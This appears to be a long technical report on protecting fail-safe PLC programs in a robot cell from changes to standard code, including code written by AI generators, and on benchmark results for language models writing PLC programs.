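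Siemens lets engineers disable safety mode so that they can change values in the safety program while the machine is running. Some of the fault checks are then inactive. Engineers have to enter the CPU password each time they disable safety mode, even if they are already logged in. Newer versions of the safety system also stop the CPU after a time limit. Users can reset the timer as often as they like, so the limit mainly helps when someone forgets to switch safety mode back on. For normal production, Siemens requires a setting that prevents anyone from disabling safety mode, and the reviewer checks this setting during acceptance.

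### Shared, stored and missing passwords

Siemens allows work without passwords during testing and commissioning, as long as the operator keeps the plant safe in other ways, but requires them before production begins. A reviewer must not accept a project without suitable access protection. In PLCnext Engineer, users have to set the controller password when they first write a project to the Safety PLC, so they cannot leave it until the rush at the end of commissioning. The recommended minimum length is only six characters.

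An open session can be as much of a problem as a missing password. In a Siemens project, access to the CPU lasts until the user cancels it or closes the project. Siemens requires users to cancel it before they leave the computer, unless the company has taken other precautions. If an engineer leaves without cancelling access, the next person at the computer does not need a password to load a changed safety program. PLCnext Engineer can log users off after a period of inactivity, but its help page still lists a ten-minute limit for the Safety PLC as a future feature.

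Siemens also warns about tools that save the CPU password or enter it automatically, because the safety data may then be unprotected against unintentional changes. This applies to any software that logs in through the engineering interface, including an AI agent.

Passwords also block only some of the ways into the controller. A person with access to the control cabinet can replace the safety program by swapping the memory card. Siemens therefore requires the operator to limit access to the CPU, for example by locking the cabinet. After a swap, the display would show a different collective signature, but someone would have to check it to notice the change.

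All these rules describe what people should do, but they don't show how many factories share one password among all shifts or write it inside the cabinet door. Anyone who relies on passwords to keep an AI tool out of the safety program should first find out how the factory uses them.

### What acceptance adds

A matching signature is good evidence that the controller contains the accepted safety program, but it is no evidence that the program is correct. The faulty program from the earlier example, with `A OR B` instead of `A AND B`, also gets a signature, and the signatures in the CPU and the project match. If the reviewer overlooks the OR and signs the record, the faulty version becomes the reference for every later comparison.

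As a general rule, Siemens expects an independent expert to carry out the acceptance. How independent the expert must be depends on the required SIL or PL. The main document is the safety summary, a printout of the settings, the hardware configuration, the signatures and, if the engineer selects that option, the full safety code. The collective signature appears at the bottom of every page, so the reviewer can tell if pages from different versions have been mixed. The reviewer also checks the number of pages and must reject a printout with missing lines, even if they are missing only because the toner ran out.

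For the robot cell, the reviewer would then check these points, among others:

- The code and the documented function tests agree with the specification of each safety function.
- The versions of the ready-made safety instructions appear in the report that belongs to the TÜV certificate.
- The settings and addresses of the fail-safe modules are correct.
- The safety program checks every value it takes from the standard program for plausibility.
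- The access protection is suitable, and nobody can disable safety mode.
- The signature in the CPU matches the one on the printout.

Several of these checks only compare two values. The first point is harder because the reviewer has to understand what the machine should do and notice if the code does something else.

Manufacturers can protect a block with a password to hide their know-how. The printout then leaves out the block's code, so the reviewer of the whole machine cannot read it. The block's author must have it accepted beforehand and supply its signature. The reviewer checks that the signature matches and relies on the earlier acceptance for the hidden code. This is convenient for a company that uses the same muting block in fifty machines, but any mistake in the block will be in every machine.

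PLCnext Engineer links the review more closely to the code by letting the reviewer set a verification mark for each network (a section of the graphical program). The software then calculates a checksum for that network and records the verification in the safety log. This makes it easier to see which parts someone has reviewed, but a reviewer short of time can set forty marks in a few minutes without reading much of the code.

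Siemens points out that commissioning tests are not enough to ensure correct software and that programmers have to guard against mistakes while writing it. The specification can also be wrong. If it allows six seconds of muting and a person can walk in behind a pallet during that time, the program can pass every test against the specification and still fail to protect that person.

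## What can go wrong in standard code that never edits the safety program?

Changing only the robot cell's standard program does not require the safety password or alter the safety signature. Such a change can still lead to injury in three ways, whether an engineer or an AI code generator wrote it. The safety program may act on a wrong value that it reads from the standard program. The standard program may contain the only protection against a hazard, without anyone having noticed. Or the standard program may stop the cell so often that safety hardware wears out early and the assumptions behind the safety design no longer hold.

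### Wrong values from the standard program

In a Siemens controller, standard code may read all of the safety program's data but may not write any of it. The safety program may read ordinary inputs and standard data blocks. In its 2022 manual, Siemens calls these standard values unsafe and says that, as a basic principle, safety programs should process only fail-safe data. It also explains what to do when that isn't possible, as is common on machines with several operating modes and an operator's screen.

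Four of these values matter most in the robot cell:

| Value | Mistake in the standard program | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Sends a reset whenever the guard door closes | The stop ends with a technician still inside |
| Operating mode | Reports service mode during production | An open door no longer stops the robot |
| Muting request | Stays on after the pallet has passed | The light curtain ignores a person |
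| Operator acknowledgment | Confirms faults automatically | An input with a loose wire goes back into use |

The reset mistake is easy to make. Suppose operators complain about walking to the reset button after every stop, and someone asks a code generator to make the cell restart faster. The new code sets the reset bit as soon as the door closes. The safety program treats this as a normal reset and ends the stop.

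To prevent this, Siemens recommends reading the reset button directly in the safety program, not through standard code. The risk assessment determines which button may reset which safety function, so changing the button should change the signature and lead to a new acceptance. Even when the safety program reads the button directly, the access rules in the 2022 manual allow standard code to overwrite the stored value of an ordinary input, but not that of a fail-safe input. Connecting the button, and any other signal that can enable movement, to a fail-safe input is therefore the stronger solution.

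The operating mode needs more thought, because the safety program has to do different things in different modes. Siemens recommends two levels of logic. Safety functions that always apply, such as the emergency stop, are on the first level. On the second level, each mode has its own safeguard. In automatic mode this is the guard door, and in service mode it is an enabling switch, which a technician inside the fence has to keep pressed. In Structured Text, the logic would look like this:

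```
S_RobotEnable := S_EStopOK
                 AND ((AutoMode AND S_DoorClosed)
                      OR (ServiceMode AND S_EnablingSwitch));
```

If the standard program wrongly signals service mode and someone opens the door, the robot still stops because nobody is pressing the enabling switch. With the simpler `S_DoorClosed OR ServiceMode`, the robot would keep running. A technician who presses the enabling switch expects the robot to move slowly, but the two-level logic still gives it power if the standard program runs it at production speed. The safety system therefore has to monitor the speed as well.

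The muting request should be only one of several conditions for muting the curtain. If the safety program also uses its own sensors and time limit, a request that stays on cannot mute the curtain by itself.

Siemens' *Safety Programming Guideline for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2017) describes a ready-made block for acknowledgments from the operator's screen. The screen must write the value 6 for exactly one cycle and then, within a minute, a second number, also for exactly one cycle. A stuck bit or a single stray write therefore has no effect. Standard code that writes both numbers in the right order has the same effect as the operator, so the block offers little protection against code written to acknowledge faults automatically.

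### Plausibility checks and the exchange interface

Whenever a safety program uses a standard value, Siemens requires a plausibility check in the safety program to make sure that the value cannot lead to a dangerous state. It gives three examples:

- Compare the value with an upper and a lower limit. If operators can enter a muting time on the screen, the safety program rejects anything above six seconds.
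- Let the value switch something off, but not on. The standard program can then stop the robot but cannot start it.
- Combine the value with safe conditions using AND. A start request then works only while the door is closed and nobody has pressed the emergency stop.

The second and third checks are stronger than a limit because they work for every possible value. If the pallets need four seconds and the standard program sends six, the value passes the limit check and the curtain stays muted for two seconds too long. Siemens admits that not every variable has a sufficiently simple plausibility check.

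Reviewers also have to find all these values. The Siemens safety documentation lists every standard variable that the safety program evaluates, except those used in blocks with know-how protection. The author of such a block has to make sure it contains the check.

Less can go wrong when the two programs exchange data through a defined interface. Siemens recommends one standard data block for each direction, containing only the exchanged data, so that it is clear which program writes and which one reads. The exchange variables of Phoenix Contact's separate safety controller have a similar purpose. According to PLCnext's *Exchanging Data between Controller and Safety PLC*, they do not carry input or output signals from the machine.

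Whether the safety password protects this interface depends on the version of TIA Portal, the engineering software. In 2017 Siemens wrote that the safety program's access permission did not cover standard data blocks used by that program. In its 2024 guideline, Siemens says that since version 16, TIA Portal asks for the safety password when someone changes such a block. Siemens also recommends defining the block's contents with a fail-safe data type, which only users with the password can edit.

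The password protects the structure of the block, but not the values in it. An AI agent needs the password to delete the variable `MutingRequest` from the block, and the safety program then has to be recompiled. But the agent can add the line `MutingRequest := TRUE;` to the conveyor code without the safety password, and the signature does not change. The interface is meant to allow this because the standard program has to be able to write its own values, so the protection has to come from the plausibility check.

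### Protective logic that nobody recognized

Siemens's rule is that every function that reduces a risk belongs in the safety program, and everything else belongs in the standard program. The risk assessment determines which functions reduce a risk. If it misses a hazard, the protection against that hazard may end up in standard code, where people can change it without a new acceptance.

The robot in the cell might lift boxes with a vacuum gripper. Before each fast swing, the standard program checks the vacuum and waits if it is too low. The designers added this check because dropped boxes cost money, and the risk assessment lists it as equipment protection. But a heavy box that comes loose during a fast swing could fly over the fence and hit someone. If an engineer asks a code generator to shorten the cycle time, removing the wait is an obvious way to do it. The guard door and light curtain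 would still work, but neither would stop the box.

Protective logic may also be a single number in the standard program, such as a limit on the robot's speed. Suppose the designers measured the stopping time at that limit to decide how far away the light curtain should be. Someone later raises the limit, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds longer to stop. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 32 centimeters in that time, so the curtain is now 32 centimeters too close. Unless the safety program monitors the speed, the robot will stop too late even though the stop command is sent on time.

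Sometimes the recommended design itself puts part of the protection in standard code. To keep a reset from restarting the machine, Siemens recommends linking the ordinary control logic to the release signal from the safety program, so that a safety stop also cancels the running command. The original conveyor code does this and then waits for the start button. A code generator might replace it with a version that looks tidier:

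```
ConveyorRun := PalletWaiting
               AND NOT ExitBlocked
               AND SafetyOK;
```

Both versions move pallets in normal production. But after a stop, `PalletWaiting` is still TRUE, so the new version starts the belt as soon as someone presses reset. A test that only checks whether pallets arrive would not find the difference. The designer can guard against this restart by making the safety program keep the power off until the run request has gone to FALSE once.

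The Siemens guidelines give no figures on how often protective logic ends up in the wrong program. The problem probably gets worse as a machine ages, because the people who knew why a line was there leave, and a comment such as "protects gripper" gives the next programmer only half the reason. Programmers can look for such lines by asking, for each condition in the standard program, whether a person nearby could get hurt if it failed at the worst moment. If so, the function should move to the safety program or have independent checks added around it, as in the DGUV circuits that use ordinary PLCs.

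### More restarts

Faulty standard code can also stop the whole CPU, which someone then has to restart. Siemens warns that the STOP state is not safety-related and that someone can easily end it by accident from a computer. After a restart, the standard program starts up as usual. The safety program's data blocks generally return to their start values, saved error information is lost, and the fail-safe input and output modules go back into use automatically.

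In the robot cell, a technician might be inside the fence when the CPU stops. If the program stored "door opened, waiting for reset" only in one of those data blocks, the restart could erase that information. The technician has closed the door behind her, so the door switch gives the same signal as it would if the cell were empty.

Siemens therefore requires restart protection in the safety program if the process does not allow such a startup. The programmer creates a variable with the start value TRUE. The safety program blocks the outputs while the variable is TRUE, and only an acknowledgment sets it to FALSE. Frequent CPU stops are then mainly a nuisance, whereas without this protection every crash of the standard program could lead to an unexpected start.

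### How frequent switching wears out a contactor

More frequent stops also wear out the contactors that cut power to the robot. Every switching operation adds wear, whether it comes from the emergency stop or from ordinary production. Siemens notes that safe actuators often do ordinary switching as well. For example, the standard program may request power for the robot, and the safety program passes the request on if all safeguards allow it. A programmer who wants to save electricity could make the standard program switch the robot off after every pallet, which would wear the contactors faster without any change to the safety program.

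Manufacturers describe wear with B10, which Lundteigen's lecture notes define as the number of cycles until 10% of a group of components have failed. B10d counts only dangerous failures, such as a contact that welds shut. If the manufacturer gives no details, designers can assume that half of all failures are dangerous, according to ReeR Safety's *Computation of the MTTFD*. B10d is then twice B10, so a contactor with a B10 of 1,000,000 cycles has a B10d of 2,000,000.

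ISO 13849-1 uses two formulas, which also appear in Schneider Electric's *Low/High Frequency Switching Architecture*:

T10d = B10d / n

MTTFd = B10d / (0.1 × n)

Here n is the number of operations per year, T10d is the time until 10% of the contactors have failed dangerously, and MTTFd is the mean time to a dangerous failure. MTTFd is always ten times T10d, because the standard rounds up the factor of about 9.5 that follows from a constant failure rate.

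To find n, Festo, a maker of pneumatic and electric drives, multiplies the operating days per year by the hours per day and by 3,600, and divides the result by the seconds between two operations. The table uses this formula for a cell that runs 16 hours a day on 240 days a year, with a B10d of 2,000,000:

| One operation every | Operations per year (n) | T10d | MTTFd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 10,000 | 200 years | 2,000 years |
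| 2.3 minutes | 100,000 | 20 years | 200 years |
| 69 seconds | 200,000 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 10 seconds | 1,382,400 | 1.4 years | 14 years |

An MTTFd of 2,000 years means that about one contactor in 2,000 fails dangerously each year before wear sets in, not that a contactor lasts 2,000 years. The calculation is valid only up to T10d, so the standard limits the operating time to that value. The standard also assumes that the machine has a mission time of 20 years, so if T10d is shorter, someone has to replace the part earlier. At 10,000 operations a year the contactor can stay in for all 20 years, but at 200,000 it needs replacing after ten.

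Real components can reach this limit too. Schneider Electric gives a B10d of 1,369,863 for one of its motor starters. To last ten years, the starter must switch at most about 137,000 times a year, or 375 times a day. ReeR Safety describes a relay with a T10d of just over seven years.

The calculated reliability may barely show the change. Designers have to cap a channel's MTTFd at 100 years, so a channel that consists only of the contactor gets the same result whether the contactor's MTTFd is 2,000 years or 100 years. If the other parts of the channel have a combined MTTFd of 150 years, the contactor's drop from 2,000 to 100 years lowers the channel's MTTFd from the 100-year limit to 60 years. In both cases the contactor goes from never needing replacement to needing it in year ten, and nobody will update the maintenance plan unless someone notices that the contactors now switch twenty times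 as often.

In a robot cell with two contactors and feedback signals, the robot still stops if one contact welds, and the safety program can detect the weld and prevent a restart. The danger is greater if both contactors are long past their replacement date.

### Tests and demands in category 2

Some safety functions have only one channel, which the control system tests at regular intervals. ISO 13849-1 calls this design category 2. If the channel fails, people have no protection until the next test finds the fault. The test therefore has to come before the next demand, which is any event that requires the safety function to act.

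The system must normally test the channel more than 100 times as often as demands occur. In *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues (2020) explain two exceptions that the standard has allowed since its 2015 edition. The ratio may fall to 25 if the designer adds 10% to the failure rate. Alternatively, the demand itself may trigger the test if the system finds the fault and reacts before the dangerous situation occurs.

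Suppose a simpler version of the robot cell has a single-channel light curtain that the controller tests once a minute. If the conveyor code positions pallets badly, the pallets interrupt the beams outside the muting period and place extra demands on the safety function.

| One demand every | Tests per demand | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 120 | Normal calculation |
| 40 minutes | 40 | Calculation with 10% added |
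| 10 minutes | 10 | Only if the demand triggers a fast enough test |

The 10% matters little. In an example by Hauke and colleagues, it raises the rate of dangerous failures from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still well within PL d. The limit of 25 matters more, because below it the simplified calculation is no longer valid and designers need a fuller one. A part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* on modeling failure rates covers tested single-channel systems, and an ISO draft of that part allows for different test rates and for mission times other than 20 years.

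Some extra demands are more dangerous than others. If the curtain has failed and a pallet passes through, nobody gets hurt. Jams are worse, because someone has to go in and clear them. If faulty stacking code causes a jam every ten minutes, staff enter so often that the guard door needs PL e instead of PL d. The frequent stops also give staff a good reason to bypass the door switch.

### Designing for arbitrary standard code

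Safety engineers can reasonably reply that a correctly designed safety program assumes the standard program can send any value at any time. If that is true, it should not matter whether an expert, a beginner or a language model wrote the standard code.

For wrong values, this reply is mostly right, and engineers can test it. In a simulator, they can replace the standard program with one that writes every possible combination of values to the exchange interface, and check whether the robot ever gets power when it should not. Twelve Boolean variables have only 4,096 combinations, but a complete test is harder than trying each one, because order and timing also matter, as the two-step acknowledgment shows. The reply is weakest for numerical values, because a wrong value can be within the permitted limits.

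The reply does not help with protective logic in the standard program, because the safety program covers only the hazards in its specification, and the flying box is not among them. Assessors can still use the assumption of arbitrary standard code by asking, in the risk assessment, whether people would remain safe if the standard program did the worst thing the machine is physically able to do.

The reply is only partly right about frequent stops. A good safety program handles every stop and restart correctly, and can count contactor operations and prevent a restart when the contactors are due for replacement. But it cannot stop the contacts from wearing or keep people from having to enter the cell to clear jams.

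To judge whether a change to the standard program affects a safety function, a reviewer has to know which lines of standard code reduce a risk, which speeds the designers assumed, and how many operations per year they used in the calculation. A company should list these before it lets an AI tool edit the standard program, then check every change against the list.

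## How well do language models write PLC code?

Language models write short PLC programs that usually work, but they often fail when several jobs share the same equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.96% of the easy cases and 24.51% of the hard ones in a simulated plant. The study tested standard code, and no published benchmark is known to include fail-safe blocks.

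### From a request to a program

A typical code generator works in these steps:

1. An engineer writes a specification, for example "run the conveyor after someone presses start, until the exit is blocked", and lists the inputs and outputs.
2. The generator searches a library for similar programs and for the manufacturer's documentation, and adds what it finds to the request.
3. The language model drafts the program, often after writing a plan.
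4. A compiler checks whether the draft follows the rules of the language.
5. If there are errors, the model receives the compiler's messages and repairs the draft. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the program compiles or the generator reaches a limit.
6. Some generators also check what the program does, either by running it with test inputs or by formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property.

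Step 2 matters more for PLC code than for a language such as Python, because little Structured Text is public and each manufacturer has its own version. Without help, a model may write control structures from Pascal, which looks similar, or call functions that the controller doesn't have. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 alone produced code that compiled in 58% of tasks for CODESYS and 27% for Siemens' TIA Portal.

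Early generators had little data to work with. Mohamad Fakih and colleagues published LLM4PLC in 2024, using models they had trained further on a small public dataset. A grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verification tool checked the code for errors, and an engineer guided the corrections. According to Yang and colleagues, the test covered 40 samples from a public code library. Agents4PLC, by Zihan Liu and colleagues, divided the work among several AI agents that retrieved examples, planned, and wrote, debugged and validated the code. At first, only 23 of its test tasks were public.

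AutoPLC does more retrieval and repair. For a control task, the model first describes the machine's states in plain language rather than pseudocode, because models tend to copy pseudocode straight into the program. The generator then selects three similar programs and a list of suitable functions. It compiles the draft in the manufacturer's engineering software, using the engineering interface of TIA Portal for Siemens. The model repairs declarations first, since one missing declaration can cause dozens of later errors.

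On 914 tasks, more than 90% of AutoPLC's programs compiled, at an average cost of about $0.13 per task. However, 718 of the tasks come from a public library of general functions, network utilities and building automation, so the result is better evidence of how well AutoPLC writes such functions than of how well it writes code to run a machine. Some of this library may also have been in the models' training data.

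### From a plant description to a diagram

Most of these generators write Structured Text. ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, wanted function block diagrams, which its customers' engineers use to control whole plants. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the documents in which a customer describes a plant in ordinary prose. In one such description, acid may flow into a chemical reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.

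The language model selects ready-made blocks from a library and lists the connections between them in a short text notation. Ordinary software then draws the diagram. The model has less to get wrong because it does not have to program the controller blocks or calculate where the lines go on the screen.

With GPT-5, the system identified the right control strategy in all 65 test cases and made 98.6% of the strategies' connections correctly. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that it could save 94 to 96% of the engineers' working time. The reactor diagram has 32 connections, so if each had a 1.4% chance of being wrong, there would be about one wrong connection in every two such diagrams, and finding it could take up some of the time saved. Kim and colleagues' comparison also notes that the *Spec2Control* study did not report program execution, so a correct diagram here means one with the expected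 connections.

### Programs that compile but do the wrong thing

A program that runs a conveyor backwards can still compile. To find such mistakes, Chen, Hu and colleagues ran generated programs and reference programs on the same inputs and compared all outputs after every scan (*Compilation Is Not Correctness*, 2026). Their benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 Structured Text tasks, most of them short.

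When eight models wrote each program in a single attempt, 84.93% of the programs compiled and 74.63% behaved like the reference. GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.68% and 84.39%. Longer programs were much more likely to be wrong:

| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21 to 40 lines | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41 to 80 lines | 72.9% | 54.6% |
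| More than 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% |

One of the failed programs, from the older model GPT-4o, was a shift register, a row of memory bits that all move along by one place. A conveyor program can use one to remember which positions hold a box. GPT-4o assigned the bits in this order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The PLC executes these lines from top to bottom, so the new value in `Q0` immediately spreads to all four bits. If the register contains 1111 and the new value is 0, the result is 0000 instead of 0111. On the conveyor, the program would lose the records of three boxes at once. Writing the same four lines in reverse order solves the problem.

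In the test, a reset two scans later set all the bits to 0 in both programs, and the outputs matched again. A tester who checked only the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong. Among 157 programs with wrong behavior, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

Most motors and valves barely react to a wrong output that lasts for one scan, which takes a few milliseconds, but many PLC programs store short signals. In the conveyor code from the robot cell, a start signal that is wrongly TRUE for a single scan would start the belt and leave it running.

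Many of the mistakes involve functions that safety logic also needs. A reviewer assigned 67 of the 157 faulty programs to four categories: timing and call order, resets and priorities, stored states, and signal edges (the moments when a signal changes). Reset and muting logic can depend on all four.

### What happens in a simulated plant

CycleBench feeds each program a prepared list of inputs. On a real machine, the inputs depend on what the program has just done. If the program closes a gripper too late, the box is out of position at the next sensor. PLCWorld reproduces this feedback with a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the machines according to the program's outputs and calculates new sensor values for the next scan.

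Kim and colleagues based the tasks on 2,201 project files and engineering documents from industry. Half of the 100 tasks involve motion control, such as positioning a table, and half involve material handling, such as passing a part from a gripper to a conveyor. Each task has several conditions with different starting positions, response times or requests, making 473 combinations in total. Four engineers reviewed the task descriptions, and 18 were revised as a result. To test the scoring rules, the researchers wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the rules caught every one in at least one condition.

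A gripper shows why the simulation is useful. In one of the easy tasks, the gripper needs between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. Suppose a program has to lift the part afterwards, and a model writes this:

```
GripTimer(IN := CloseGripper, PT := T#150ms);
LiftUp := GripTimer.Q;
```

The lift starts 150 milliseconds after the command to close. If the gripper takes 100 milliseconds, everything works. If it takes 200, which the specification allows, the lift goes up without the part. The commands come in the right order in both cases, so a test that looks only at the order of the outputs would pass the program. The program should wait for the sensor:

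```
LiftUp := CloseGripper AND Holding;
```

The robot cell's vacuum check has the same purpose as `Holding`. If a code generator replaced the check with a fixed wait, the robot could begin a fast swing before it had a firm grip on the box.

PLCWorld gives two separate scores. A case counts as a success if the plant reaches the required state in time and in the right way. It counts as a safety violation if the program breaks a safety constraint from the task description at any point, even if the task then succeeds. The constraints are part of the specification that the model receives. The table shows the results for programs that each model wrote in a single attempt (the combined success rates follow from the separate results for motion control and material handling):

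| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Violations, hard motion control | Violations, hard material handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% | 65.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 75.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 72.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
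| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 57.1% |

Violation rates include only programs that ran in the simulator. GPT-4o's rate for motion control looks low partly because most of its programs did not run.

GPT-5.5 did as well on medium tasks as on easy ones, but much worse on hard ones. An easy task has one basic function, a medium task combines several functions of one job, and a hard task has independent jobs that share machines or space. The robot cell is probably a medium task, because the robot and the conveyor work on the same pallet. Two robots taking turns on one conveyor would make it a hard one. Sharing may not be the only cause of the drop. Hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with nine for easy ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that their results do not separate these effects.

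GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, which gives 1,419 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Task completed, no violation | 873 |
| Task completed, but with a violation | 16 |
| Task failed, no violation | 289 |
| Task failed, with a violation | 215 |
| Program did not pass the first check | 26 |

The first check covers only the format of the program and its inputs and outputs. Of the 1,393 cases that passed it, 520 (37.33%) failed or violated a constraint. Requiring the program to pass a real compiler seems to make little difference to this rate. When AutoPLC used GPT-5.5 and its final program compiled in CODESYS, 179 of 452 cases (39.6%) still failed or violated a constraint.

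Most violations occurred when the task also failed, so an ordinary production test would reveal a problem with the program. The 16 cases that completed the task with a violation would look like successes. The 289 failures without a violation may also matter for safety, because on a real machine someone often has to go inside the fence to clear a jam. Few of the failed programs were just slow, since doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 1.34 percentage points.

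These figures come from a simulator that nobody has compared with measurements on physical machines and that does not model contact forces or bending parts. In the main test, each model had one attempt and could not use a compiler or see the simulation. An engineer would normally run the program, see the lift go up empty and ask the model for a correction.

The tests also omit the strongest models released in September 2026, although they include Gemini 3.8 Flash from that month. Newer models would probably do better. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 2% of all cases, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed 63%. Some of this improvement is in following the required format, since about 85% of GPT-4o's cases failed the first check. On CycleBench, the two models are much closer, at 73% and 84%.

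### The same misreading in the program and its check

A generator that checks its own program can still miss a mistake if the model misinterpreted the specification. Kim and colleagues found an example when they rebuilt Agents4PLC for their benchmark. In their version, GPT-5.5 writes both the program and the properties that a formal verification tool checks the program against.

The task was to release a part from a gripper onto a receiver. A sensor called X22 confirms that the receiver has received the part. The model took it to mean that the receiver was ready for the part, so the program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. In simplified form, with `Received` for X22:

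```
OpenGripper := StartRequest AND Received;
```

The gripper does not open until the receiver has received the part, which cannot happen until the gripper opens. In the simulation, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the three conditions.

The properties contained the same misreading. One of them required X22 to be TRUE whenever the program opened the gripper before the task was complete. The program met this requirement, and the tool reported success. The tool also had no model of the plant. It treated X22 as an input that could become TRUE at any time, so it could not detect that the program would wait forever.

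This mistake was harmless because the part stayed in the gripper. In the robot cell, a model might treat "guard door closed" as "nobody is inside the fence". It could then write a program that restarts the robot when the door closes, and a test that expects the restart.

Tests that a model writes for its own code are often wrong in other ways. Chen and colleagues ran such tests on reference programs for a sample of 24 tasks. Of the 138 test sets that gave repeatable results, only 75 accepted the reference program completely, and the other 63 would have rejected a correct program.

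People who write tests also make mistakes. For *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers review 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark before using them. The engineers found defects in the expected properties of 43 tasks, including wrong constants and contradictions. Some properties were true of any program, so checking them could not reveal a mistake. After further review, the researchers revised 53 tasks.

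### Whether repair and testing help

SemaPLC, from the Chinese manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA, has more checks than the earlier generators. An AI agent compares the program with the specification, compiles it, loads a test copy into a running controller environment, sets the inputs and reads the outputs. If the agent changes even one line, it has to repeat every check. DGUV's rule for changes to safety software follows a similar principle.

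In one example from a refinery, the program had to set a controller to 500 when the flow was low and to 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. The first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. When the agent simulated low flow, it saw the wrong number and corrected the program. A compiler could not have found this mistake, since both numbers are valid.

On the 117 revised tasks, SemaPLC's programs passed in 72.6% of cases on average across seven models. Without the tools and the PLC-specific instructions, the same models reached 55.3%. Other researchers got less out of such systems:

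| Generator | CycleBench, eight models | PLCWorld, GPT-5.5 | SemaPLC's 117 tasks, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without these additions | 74.6% | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| LLM4PLC | 74.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% |
| Agents4PLC | 76.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| AutoPLC | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| SemaPLC | 45.9% (GPT-4o only) | 55.4% | 72.6% |

Each column uses different tasks and a different definition of success, so the percentages are comparable only within a column. The right baseline for SemaPLC on CycleBench is GPT-4o alone, which reached 72.8%. In PLCWorld, the differences from GPT-5.5 alone are small enough that they could be due to chance.

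Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Chen and colleagues rebuilt the systems. They had to leave out the formal verification in LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, and they replaced the CODESYS compiler in AutoPLC with another one. Developers also know best how to set up their own systems and tend to publish tests that suit those systems.

The extra steps also help less with better models. Chen and colleagues built a generator that writes five versions of a program, repairs those that do not compile, and uses tests to pick one. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 58.5% to 73.8%, but that of GPT-5.5 only from 84.4% to 86.7%. On average, it used about nine times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as a single attempt.

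Companies may still find these tools worthwhile. Tu and colleagues say that teams on internal projects reported an average of 45% less development time using AI agents, and that one team finished the programs for an urgent customer order in a day. They do not say how many mistakes engineers found in this code during commissioning. Siemens, Beckhoff and other manufacturers already offer AI assistants for their engineering software.

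### What "safety" means in a benchmark

The violation rates in PLCWorld cover violations of rules for ordinary control code, such as "do not start before the start signal" or "do not move into a space that another machine occupies", rather than failures of safety functions. Breaking one of these rules might injure someone or only bend a tool. Kim and colleagues state that their safety score is not a certification.

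| | Constraint in PLCWorld | Certified safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | The task description | A risk assessment of the machine |
| What carries it out | The generated standard program | A sensor, the safety program and an actuator |
| What people measure | Share of simulated cases with a violation | Dangerous hardware failures per hour, along with tests and reviews of the logic |

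*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes a Siemens emergency-stop example in which the fail-safe controller and its input and output modules together have 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. This rate covers only random hardware failures, while PLCWorld's 65.12% measures mistakes in the program, so neither figure can be converted into the other, and a benchmark score can't be used to derive a SIL or PL.

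The violation rates support designing the safety program on the assumption that the standard program could contain any code. This assumption is realistic for generated code that nobody has tested yet, since GPT-5.5 broke rules written in its instructions, though it may seem too pessimistic for code written by an experienced engineer.

A specification may not show which rules protect people. In the description of the chemical reactor, the limits of 20% and 90% are there "to ensure safe operation", but someone has to assess the risk to decide whether this interlock belongs in the safety program. A generator given only the description might treat the interlock like any other connection in the diagram.

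### The missing test of fail-safe blocks

PLCWorld, CycleBench and the tasks used for SemaPLC contain no fail-safe blocks. Their results do not carry over directly to such blocks, because all three test Structured Text, and programmers have to write fail-safe blocks for Siemens systems in ladder or function block diagrams. *Spec2Control* shows that a model can produce function block diagrams, but for process control with ABB's own libraries.

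Language models may do better on safety programs because these are usually short, they use fewer operations and data types, and much of the difficult logic is in ready-made blocks for functions such as muting and emergency stops. In CycleBench, models got short programs right far more often than long ones.

Other features make safety programs harder to write. A safety program has to respond correctly when a wire breaks, when the two channels of a door switch disagree, or when someone tapes down the reset button. PLCWorld varies response times and starting positions within the limits of the specification, but its sensors report the true state of the plant. When Tu and colleagues compared the outputs of running programs, they excluded alarm and fault signals from the score. A benchmark for the robot cell's safety program would have to include such faults and a person who walks into the cell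 behind a pallet.

Safety code would also have to meet a higher standard. In CycleBench, about one in eight programs was wrong even when the reference had no more than 20 lines. An engineer can often find a mistake in conveyor code by watching the belt, but a mistake in guard door logic may not show until someone opens the door while the robot is moving.

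## Are robot programs separated from robot safety settings in the same way?

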